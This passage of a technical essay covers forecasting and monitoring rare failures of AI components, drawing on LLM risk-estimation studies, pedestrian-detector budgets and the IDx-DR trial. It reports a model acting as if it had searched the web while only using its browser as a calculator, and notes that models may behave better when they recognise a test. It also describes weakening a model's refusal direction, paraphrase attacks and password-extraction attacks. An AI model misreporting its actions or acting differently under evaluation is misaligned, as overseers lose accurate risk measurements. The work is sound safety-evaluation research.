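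To make the copy, Angell and colleagues compare the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. If they remove too much, the copy's harmful answers no longer resemble the original's and the weights become erratic, so they blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's and switch back to the original after the first few words. They choose the settings using a pilot run on a tenth of the questions.

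The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. But the comparison leaves out every question for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, that was 82% of the questions. Plain sampling can't confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question put to Phi-4. If the copy rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, most runs will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

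The method also needs access to the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only the model's answers. They split a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiply the probabilities, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give one in a million. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4, give extremely long answers. But they used artificial prompts, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often this would happen in deployment. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

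When an event's probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate the probability as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. In tests on small models, a new method with little bias often did best when both errors were penalized about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. A safety assessor should prefer the score that penalizes underestimates more, but a method's tendency to overestimate by an unknown amount does not make its estimates upper bounds.

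### A forecast for new wordings

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk of unseen queries. They had another language model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, for a total of 7,725 queries, and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. They took F(t) directly from the test set and put it into 1 − F(t)ⁿ. The predicted chances of exceeding various thresholds were close to the actual ones.

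This task is much easier than a developer's. The deployment set is only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. With 25 rewordings of each question, a random split almost certainly puts some version of every question in both sets, so the forecast covers only new wordings of the same questions.

Without a fitted tail, the forecast also fails above the highest risk in the test set. The formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of the roughly 5,400 deployment queries will exceed a threshold just below that risk, but zero chance that any will exceed one just above it, however many queries follow. Yet the riskiest of all 7,725 test and deployment queries has a 70% chance of being in the deployment set, so a deployment query will probably exceed every risk in the test set. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the tail fit of Jones and colleagues, which would remove this limit,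 but the winner's curse would then tend to make the ten highest estimates too high.

### Whether the test queries match those in use

Both forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next answer, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst forecast was for GPT-5.4 using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2, which is 21 times as high.

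Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' queries between those two releases therefore had a fairly small effect, which supports the assumption for misbehaviour common enough to be counted. The evidence is weaker for rarer failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

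Their study also shows that tests can be recognisably different from real use. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the model's runs on traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of its real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured risks will be too low for every query, including the ten that determine the line.

A very small difference between test and deployment queries can ruin a forecast of the worst case. Suppose two in every million deployment queries are of a dangerous kind absent from the test distribution. The two distributions would look alike in almost any overall comparison, but a million deployment queries would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that such a gap in the tail can be arbitrarily large for a large enough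 deployment, however small the overall difference is by two standard measures.

### Users who rephrase their requests

Jones and colleagues simulate attackers who don't learn from refusals, but real attackers try again in different words. Angell and colleagues show how much rewording can help. An ordinary paraphrase of one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the questions in their original wording, and to 61% in the riskiest of the 25 rewordings.

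Persistent users therefore make the riskiest queries more common than they were in the test. If a forecaster can argue that every high-risk query will become at most 100 times as common, they can use a result by Schwarzer and Niekum to allow for this by forecasting for 100 times as many queries. In the earlier example, this raises the forecast for a million queries from 6.5% to 30%. But the forecaster can't tell from the test whether 100 is the right number.

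### Tails that change shape

The line can fail even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, if the test is too small to include a rare, dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against that model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast of the highest risk was typically off by a factor of about 57. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, the error rose to a factor of about 5,000.

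They also found underestimates on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual highest risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

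In contrast, the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too low only 34% of the time. Their queries for each substance all came from the same model given the same instructions, so they probably included fewer unusual kinds of query than real conversations do. On some other WildChat scores, such as answer length, the line's forecasts tended to be too high, probably because those scores have a ceiling and the line doesn't.

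Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error to about a third. The training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so it makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't make it a cautious bound.

### A point forecast without checked coverage

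Neither language-model study provides an interval whose coverage has been checked. Jones and colleagues give a single number for each forecast and leave uncertainty estimates to later work. Angell and colleagues calculate a probability for each threshold. An assessor could use these probabilities to derive an upper limit on the worst risk, but Angell and colleagues don't report how often such limits would hold.

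Jones and colleagues forecast the level of risk that one query in n exceeds on average, so even if the line is exactly right, the riskiest of n queries will exceed the forecast 63% of the time. Their forecasts were too low less often than that, partly because the usual way of fitting the line tends to make it too steep, as Schwarzer and Niekum show, which raises the forecasts. To be 99% sure that no query in n uses will exceed the limit, an assessor has to forecast for about 100n queries. In the example, this raises the limit for a million queries from 6.5% to 30%.

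That limit is still calculated as if the line were known. Ten points give only a rough estimate of its slope, with a standard error of about a third at best, even if the tail is perfectly straight. If the risk at 1,000 queries stays fixed and the slope varies by two standard errors either way, the forecast for a million queries ranges from 0.2% to 30%.

A forecaster could instead learn the margin from past errors, using the conformal method for past deployments. If each of the 19 substances counts as one data point, there are just enough for a 95% bound but far too few for a 99% bound. The bound would also apply only to forecasts over a similar range, and nobody has yet measured the errors of forecasts that extrapolate from a thousand queries to a billion.

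## From a prediction to a release decision

Engineers can use a performance forecast to decide whether to release a component only if they have a requirement to compare it with. For a component that could injure someone, they derive that requirement from the accident rate that society will tolerate.

### From an accident rate to a miss rate

Suppose a regulator tolerates one accident per million hours of driving from undetected pedestrians. A car comes across a pedestrian in danger 0.02 times an hour, or once every 50 hours. If the pedestrian detector misses, a fallback such as a radar-based brake may still stop the car, but it fails in 1% of those cases. An accident happens only when both fail, so the detector's miss rate m has to satisfy

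0.02 × m × 0.01 ≤ 1/1,000,000

The detector must therefore miss no more than 0.5% of pedestrians. Under the zero-failure rule, testers can show this at 95% confidence if the detector misses no pedestrians in 598 independent encounters.

Those encounters would take about 30,000 hours of ordinary driving, whereas showing the accident rate directly would take about three million hours without an accident. The whole reduction comes from assuming that the fallback fails only 1% of the time, and that assumption needs evidence too. To show it at 95% confidence, testers need to see the fallback catch 299 misses without a failure. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 200 would need about 60,000 encounters to produce that many misses. Engineers can instead test the fallback with the detector switched off, but the fallback then faces ordinary pedestrians rather than the difficult ones the detector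 misses.

Fog can make both systems fail on the same pedestrians. If the fallback fails in 10% of the cases that the detector misses in fog, the permitted miss rate there drops to 0.05%, and the test takes 5,990 encounters in fog. An average over all weather can hide the problem. If 5% of encounters happen in fog, and the detector misses 4.2% of pedestrians there and 0.3% elsewhere, its overall miss rate is just under 0.5%, so it passes, but the car has 4.8 accidents per million hours. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends a separate target for each class of scenario, which would reveal the high miss rate in fog.

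### Mistakes in dividing up the budget

ISO 21448, an international standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without any malfunction, gives a longer version of this calculation as an example. It multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that someone is exposed to it, that nobody can control the situation, and that the harm is severe. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, just as the fallback's failure rate depends on fog.

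They also object that the example allows for only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. In the pedestrian example, needless braking can also cause accidents. If it gets half of the budget, the limit on misses falls to 0.25% and the test needs 1,197 encounters.

Their other objection is that the example takes the probabilities as known from field data, when these probabilities partly depend on the system itself. For instance, a self-driving car that uses motorways more often will follow more lorries and so encounter more ice falling off their roofs. The figure of 0.02 encounters an hour could likewise change if a software update sent cars through more town centres.

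Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If engineers show the detector's miss rate and the fallback's failure rate at 95% confidence each, they can be only 90% confident of both together, because the 5% error permitted in each test adds up. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule. To keep 95% confidence overall, they can test each part at 97.5%, which takes 736 encounters for the detector and 368 caught misses for the fallback.

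### The possible decisions

Suppose testers run the detector through 2,000 independent encounters, and it must find at least 99.5% of the pedestrians. In the table, each end of an interval is a one-sided 95% confidence bound.

| Interval for the detection rate | Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 99.5% (2 misses: 99.69–99.98%) | Release | The tests resemble the intended use |
| Across 99.5% (6 misses: 99.41–99.87%) | Test more | The tests cost less than they are likely to gain |
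| Below 99.5% (30 misses: 98.0–98.9%) | Refuse | The misses occur in all conditions |
| Across or below | Restrict the operating conditions | The misses occur mainly in conditions that the car can recognise and avoid |
| Across or below | Add or improve a fallback | Another system can catch the misses |
| Across or below | Allow abstention | The component can recognise its doubtful cases, and someone can take over in time |

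The detector with 30 misses may still be usable. If 28 of them happened in 200 encounters in fog, it missed only two pedestrians in the other 1,800, and its lower bound there is 99.65%. The developer could release it for clear weather only. But if the engineers picked out fog because they had seen the misses, they need new encounters to confirm the result.

A better fallback would also help. If it failed in 0.2% of the missed cases instead of 1%, the permitted miss rate would rise to 2.5%, and the detector would pass even with its 30 misses. The developer would then have to show that the fallback's failure rate is that low, which takes 1,497 missed cases that the fallback caught.

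Some failures should stop a release regardless of the interval. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes first rejecting any system that breaks a fixed rule, then weighing the likelihood and severity of failures for the remaining systems.

### When further testing is worth its cost

If every miss rate was equally plausible before the test, the detector with six misses now has a 13% chance of falling short. An assessor who considers a false acceptance 99 times as bad as a false rejection has to refuse it for now. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.87R, where R is the loss from a false rejection, so even a perfect further test could not be worth more than 0.87R.

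A real test is worth less. After another 4,300 encounters, the assessor could accept the detector if it missed at most 12 more pedestrians, which has about a 40% chance. The test is worth about 0.32R after allowing for the few false acceptances that would follow. The developer should therefore pay for it only if it costs less than about a third of the loss from a false rejection.

Testing takes many more encounters as the true miss rate approaches the limit. The table lists how many encounters testers need for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the detector's miss rate is at most 0.5%.

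| True miss rate | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,260 |
| 0.3% | about 6,300 |
| 0.45% | nearly 120,000 |

If early results suggest a miss rate of 0.45%, the money is probably better spent on improving the detector than on measuring its miss rate more precisely.

Testers also need a plan that lets them continue after a miss. Under a zero-failure plan, a single failure forces them to start again. The main advantage of a sequential test is that they can continue, checking after each failure whether the record fits an acceptable failure rate or an unacceptable one. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that a sequential test at 99% confidence can finish with less driving than the zero-failure plan only if it rejects good systems more than about 92% of the time. The calculation for the detector with six misses also lets testers extend the test, because it updates a prior belief,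 but it doesn't guarantee a maximum rate of false acceptances.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness, and refers patients who have more than a mild case. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the decision.

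The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took better and wider images. Three expert readers graded these images to establish the correct answers. Full results were available for 819 people, of whom 198 had the disease and 621 did not. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears.

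| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 173 of 198, or 87.4% | 556 of 621, or 89.5% |
| Main estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Stated goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Value that the formal test had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |

The main estimate of specificity corrects for a decision partway through the trial to recruit more people at high risk.

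The lower bound for specificity was above the goal of 82.5%. For sensitivity, the point estimate exceeded the goal of 85%, but the lower bound was 81.8%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that sensitivity was at least 85%. The formal test compared the bounds with lower values, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. A reader could miss this because the FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, gives 85% and 82.5% as the performance thresholds. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect 173 or more of 198 patients about one time in five. IDx-DR would have had to detect about 179 of them to put the lower bound above 85%.

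The choice of comparison makes a large difference for weaker systems. By a simple binomial calculation, a system with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass the formal test about 36% of the time, but its observed sensitivity would exceed 85% only about 3% of the time. The point estimate therefore protected somewhat better against weaker systems than the formal test did.

The decision to authorise the system still looks reasonable, because wrongly rejecting it would have been harmful. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists examining patients directly had detected between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. IDx-DR's errors were also mostly in milder cases, and it detected 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in immediate danger.

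Forty people had no complete expert grading. In the worst case, where IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%. The lower bound would still have been above 75%, but the point estimate would have fallen below 85%.

IDx-DR can also abstain. It reported insufficient image quality for 33 people the experts had graded, ten of whom had the disease. The FDA's conditions require staff to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist. If all 33 were referred, 88.0% of people with the disease would get a referral, and specificity would drop to 86.3%.

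An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's wider and better reference images, less experienced photographers and less selected patients. Anyone who based the release decision on the laboratory figure would have greatly underestimated how many patients the system would miss. The FDA restricted its authorisation to adults without an earlier diagnosis and to the one camera model used in the trial. The University of Iowa (2018) reported that one of its clinics began using the system that June.

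### Certified abstention

Evaluators can also test the rule by which a component abstains, and certify the component's accuracy on the cases it answers. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study components that answer only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. The certificate means that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every certified group of cases has an error rate below a chosen limit, such as 10%, among the answered cases.

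Testers have to fix the score, the groups and the order in which they will try the thresholds before they draw a fresh labelled sample. For each group, they start at a planned threshold and calculate the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate of the answered cases. If the bound is below the limit, they lower the threshold so that the component answers more cases, and test again. They stop at the first failure and certify the last threshold that passed. If no threshold passes for a group, the component answers no cases in that group. With several groups, the testers also apply the Bonferroni correction.

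Certification can take a lot of labels. If the error limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, testers need 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of certifying a single group. For 50 groups, they need 450 cases in each. If the true error rate is 9%, they need 13,407 cases in each of the 50 groups, or about 670,000 altogether.

Certifying a component reduces the share of cases it answers. Priye and colleagues measured this share, which they call coverage, on four tasks. The averages in the table include runs that produced no certificate.

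| Task | Success rate without abstention | Share answered, one certificate, 80% target | Same, 90% target | Share answered, a certificate per group, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing software tools (4 groups) | 83% | 79% | 17% | 9% |
| Blocking abusive comments (5 groups) | 89% | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions (7 groups) | 86% | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommending films (18 groups) | 76% | 65% | 32% | 4% |

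The lesion classifier is right 86% of the time without abstaining, but to be certified at 90% it must abstain on nearly half of its cases. Testers can often certify more cases by merging groups. In tests on requests to a digital assistant, forbidding merges between different kinds of request lowered the share answered by 17 to 25 percentage points. That reduction may be acceptable for a safety decision, because merging groups can hide a weakness in one of them.

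The certificate doesn't cover what happens to the unanswered cases. If the lesion classifier answers 52% of cases, doctors get the other 48%, which are probably harder than average. An error rate measured for doctors on ordinary cases would be too low for these, for the same reason that the fallback brake's 1% can be too low in fog. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, adds that someone can manipulate a component's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. Assessors should therefore count both errors and abstentions in each group.

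Abstention rules differ in the strength of their guarantees. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) let a robot abstain when all of its candidate actions seem unsafe. The aim was for at most 5% of executed actions to be unsafe. In repeated random splits of the data, that limit held 86% of the time while the robot acted on 78% of decisions. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, whereas the certificate of Priye and colleagues limits the chance that one particular sample misleads the tester. *BOKBO*'s formula also counts unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including abstentions, so if the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit allows 6.4% of its actions to be unsafe.

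### Certificates after a shift

Like other bounds from test data, a certificate can fail when the mix of cases changes. Priye and colleagues changed the mix of requests to a digital assistant so that 30% were outside the range it could handle. With the old thresholds, 75.3% of its answers were correct, below the target of 90%.

When the testers knew exactly how the mix had changed, they could reweight the old data. This raised the share of correct answers to 93.5%, but the assistant answered only 45.5% of requests. When they had to estimate the change, it answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which is below the target.

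Priye and colleagues also simulated a change that reweighting can't correct, by turning some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, and the assistant answered about half of the requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate, so the assistant abstained on every request. This is safer than false confidence if someone can take over, but a hospital or call centre that has cut its staff because of the component may have nobody available.

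### Who should set the threshold

The public and its regulators should choose the tolerable accident rate, because people other than the developer bear the risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), the United Nations and European Union rules on automated driving both use human driving as the baseline. Engineers can then derive the component's limit from the tolerable rate, since they know what the rest of the system does. The developer shouldn't make the final decision on the rate, the limit or which conditions count. Under the European Commission's rules for approving automated vehicles, the authority chooses the combinations of speed, targets and road curvature for the tests.

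Someone also has to choose the confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe one and uses 67% in its example. In the accident-budget example, 67% confidence requires 222 encounters without a miss, compared with 598 at 95% and 919 at 99%. The detector with six misses in 2,000 encounters passes at confidence levels up to about 87% and fails above that, so anyone who chooses the level after seeing those misses is in effect deciding whether to release the detector.

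IDx paid for its own trial, and the researchers designed it with advice from the FDA on the endpoints and statistical tests. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the goals reflected both regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. Expected enrolment is a legitimate reason to change the size of a trial, but it has no bearing on how many missed cases patients should accept. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that, under a later arrangement, the manufacturer takes on contractual liability instead of the clinician, which gives the company a direct interest in a careful threshold.

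The trial was well protected against after-the-fact adjustments. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end. The statisticians could not see the system's answers, and nobody did an interim analysis. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a trial of a successor system. The researchers publicly registered that trial's endpoints and tests on March 29, 2023, 26 days after enrolment began. They may well have settled the plan earlier, but registering it before the first patient enrolled would have proved that they had.

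A goal loses its purpose if people can excuse falling short of it afterwards. According to Innolitics, another retinopathy system's specificity was slightly below its goal when it used two images per eye. The explanation was that this "does not involve any risks", because sensitivity was high. But whoever set the goal presumably knew that false alarms do less harm than missed disease.

Sometimes a threshold turns out to be wrong. Singh and colleagues first counted any robot action that used more than 50 newtons of force as unsafe, which gave a violation rate of 45%. But experts exceeded 50 newtons in 92% of demonstrations with butter. Setting separate limits based on what experts did in each task cut the rate to 8.6% without any change to the robot, and made the 5% target feasible. The experts' behaviour is a good reason to revise the limit for normal handling. But the new limit for butter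 is 260 newtons, and a force that is normal for the task could still injure a hand in the gripper. When a threshold has to change after a test, someone other than the developer should approve the reason, and the component should have to pass again on new data.

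## Monitoring whether the prediction still holds

Once a component is in use, its operator can check the forecast made before release against the component's actual performance. Suppose a developer forecast, with 99% confidence, that a pedestrian detector would miss at most 1% of pedestrians, and the requirement allows 2%. The operator labels a random sample of encounters and raises an alarm if the sample gives strong evidence of a miss rate above 1%. If the miss rate is above 1%, either the forecast was wrong from the start or conditions have changed. Setting the alarm at 1% instead of 2% can give the operator time to act before the detector exceeds the 2% limit.

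The quickest response is usually a fallback, such as slowing the car down and relying on its radar. If the misses cluster in one condition, such as dusk, the operator can restrict the detector to other conditions. Retraining takes longer, and the new version needs its own test. If none of these works, the operator has to withdraw the detector. The operator and the developer should agree on these steps before release, because after an alarm both have reasons to dismiss it.

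### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 1% level has a 1% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs it on a fresh batch every week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% after a year and 93% after five years. Retesting the whole growing record each week raises the chance more slowly, because the tests share data. But if the true miss rate is exactly at the limit, a false alarm is still certain to happen eventually.

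Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated data with a known average of 60% and recalculated an ordinary 90% lower bound as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000. The share of runs in which the bound had exceeded 60% at least once soon passed the 10% that a 90% bound allows. With a bound designed for continuous checking, the share stayed within 10%.

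Dividing the permitted error among the checks also works, but it weakens the test. If the total permitted error is 10% and each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the fortieth check gets about 1 in 11 trillion, and the bound stops narrowing as data arrive. A more gradual division leaves the fortieth check about 1 in 26,000. Even then, the bound was looser than the sequential one at every sample size Podkopaev and Ramdas tried.

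### A bet against the forecast

A sequential test allows the operator to look after every case. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one as a series of bets against the claim that the component is still safe. The score starts at 1, and after t cases it is

M = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

Here z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, ε is the alarm level, and λ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing the outcome. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1.01, each miss roughly doubles the score and each detection multiplies it by 0.9899.

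If the true miss rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair or unfavourable bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100. So if the operator raises the alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm over the detector's whole life is at most 1%. To keep that chance to at most δ, the operator sets the alarm threshold at 1/δ.

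### How long a doubling takes to show

Because the score grows by multiplication, its logarithm grows by addition. If the miss rate has risen to 2%, the average growth per case is

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln 0.9899 = 0.0039

The logarithm has to reach ln 100, which is 4.6, so the alarm takes about 4.6/0.0039, or 1,180 labelled cases. The true average is slightly higher, because the last miss usually carries the score past 100. In general, if the rate is r and the operator has chosen the best bet for that rate, the delay is about

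ln(1/δ) / [r ln(r/ε) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − ε))]

| Alarm level | Actual miss rate | Labelled cases until the alarm | Misses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 110 | 6 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,180 | 24 |
| 1% | 1.2% | about 24,000 | 290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 119,000 | 24 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | about 12 million | 24 |

The test needs about 24 misses to detect a doubling of the miss rate, however rare misses are. When they are rare, that many can take years to appear, and each one may have injured somebody. If the operator labels only one encounter in 50, the alarm in the second row comes after about 59,000 encounters and 1,180 misses. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that detection takes longer when the rise in risk is smaller. The monitor that Priye and colleagues used with their certificates detected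 a small shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

Changing δ makes less difference. At a false-alarm probability of 10% the doubling takes about 590 cases, and at 0.1% about 1,770.

A long good record also delays the alarm. During 10,000 cases at a miss rate of exactly 1%, the logarithm of the score falls by about 31. If the rate then doubles, the score must first make up that loss, and the delay grows to about 9,100 cases. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test at every case, which amounts to never letting the score fall below 1 before the next bet, but this gives up the lifetime guarantee. According to a result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite, the average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ, which is only 100 cases for a δ of 1%. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 cases, the operator has to raise the alarm threshold from 100 to 100,000, and the delay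 becomes about 2,900 cases.

### Three monitors

Podkopaev and Ramdas developed their monitor for operators who can get true labels for the cases they check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended it to work with a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. Timans and colleagues designed theirs for conditions that may shift repeatedly and in unknown ways. All three limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to δ.

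| | Podkopaev and Ramdas | Zhang and colleagues | Timans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm when | A lower bound on the error rate in use exceeds an upper bound on the test error plus a tolerance | The same, but unlabelled cases help to estimate both error rates | The betting score reaches 1/δ |
| Error rate monitored | Average since release | Average since release | Current rate |
| Assumptions | Independent cases; a loss with a fixed range | The same, with labelled and unlabelled cases drawn from the same conditions | A loss with a fixed range; a label after each decision |

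### Monitoring with labels for every case

The tolerance lets Podkopaev and Ramdas ignore harmless shifts. They tested this by feeding a small network batches of 50 images of handwritten digits, some of them distorted, with an alarm for a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Moving the digits sideways was the only distortion that consistently and seriously harmed the network's accuracy, though it probably looks the mildest to a person. In another test, they monitored a classifier whose sets of possible labels should contain the right one 90% of the time. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently reduced this coverage by more than the permitted five percentage points.

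These tolerances are too wide for most safety requirements. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, uncertainty about the original error rate added about 2.5 percentage points to a tolerance of five, so an alarm required evidence of a rise of about 7.5 points. A monitor with those settings would not raise an alarm if the miss rate rose from 1% to 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed alarm level, which suits a release forecast better because the forecast bound already includes the uncertainty from testing.

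The average since release also changes slowly. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in its first 100,000 encounters and 2% after that, the average takes another 100,000 encounters to reach 1.5%.

According to *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), researchers have used sequential tests to monitor not just error rates but also calibration, fairness and the performance of forecasts.

### Monitoring with few labels

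Zhang and colleagues use a second model to label the unlabelled cases, then correct its mistakes using the cases with true labels. Their estimate at each step is

w × (error rate on unlabelled cases, by the model's labels) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − w × (error rate on labelled cases, by the model's labels)

The weight w sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose w is 1 and the model estimates an error rate of 5% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases it estimates 4%, but the true rate is 6%. The model's estimate is two points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 7%. If the operator sets w using only earlier data, the correction removes the model's bias on average however bad the model is, though a bad model makes the estimate noisier. Monitors without labels, including those that watch for disagreement between models, need an assumption about how the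 inputs relate to the correct answers.

In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and δ was 25%. Zhang and colleagues first tested an image classifier on photographs that gradually became noisier. The classifier's average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 when it used the unlabelled data and at about step 800 when it did not. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm in the period tested.

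They then gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The labels-only monitor raised the alarm at about step 530. Adding unlabelled data, with the weakest labelling model and a fixed weight, brought the alarm forward by only two or three steps. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a weight that adapted to past data, the alarm came at about step 450, which cut the delay after the error passed the limit by about a third.

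The gain may disappear when failures are rare. The correction widens the range of values that each estimate can take, and the bound has to allow for this. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay, which one can apply to a rise from 1% to 2% with a δ of 1%. Suppose the labelling model finds the right overall miss rate and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.8 with the true ones. With the best setting of the bound in each case, the formula gives these delays:

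| Monitor | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Labels only | about 2,400 |
| Unlabelled data at full weight | about 2,480 |
| Unlabelled data at half weight | about 1,960 |

The betting test needs only about 1,180 labels to detect the same rise, so for rare failures the choice of test can matter more than the unlabelled data. However, the betting test limits false alarms only if the miss rate never goes above 1%. The other monitors still limit them if the miss rate goes above 1% for a while, as long as its average stays below 1%.

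### Monitoring under repeated shifts

Timans and colleagues track one betting score for each possible setting of a component, such as the threshold at which it flags an image as unfamiliar. The operator stops using a setting when its score reaches 1/δ. If no settings remain, the component needs an update. The false-alarm guarantee covers each setting separately, so it needs a further correction if the operator keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

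In their main test, they replaced images of the animals and vehicles that a classifier was trained to recognize with photographs of house numbers, whose share rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The limit on the error rate and the permitted false-alarm rate were both 10%. They compared their score with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the observed average error passes 10%, and with a test similar to that of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Some versions used only the latest 50 steps. The percentages are the share of settings with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

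| Data used | Labels per step | Simple average | Betting score | Test similar to Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 1 | 408 steps, 4% | 563 steps, 0% | 807 steps, 0% |
| Latest 50 steps | 1 | 77 steps, 71% | 349 steps, 0% | 833 steps, 0% |
| Latest 50 steps | 50 | 74 steps, 0% | 131 steps, 0% | 598 steps, 0% |

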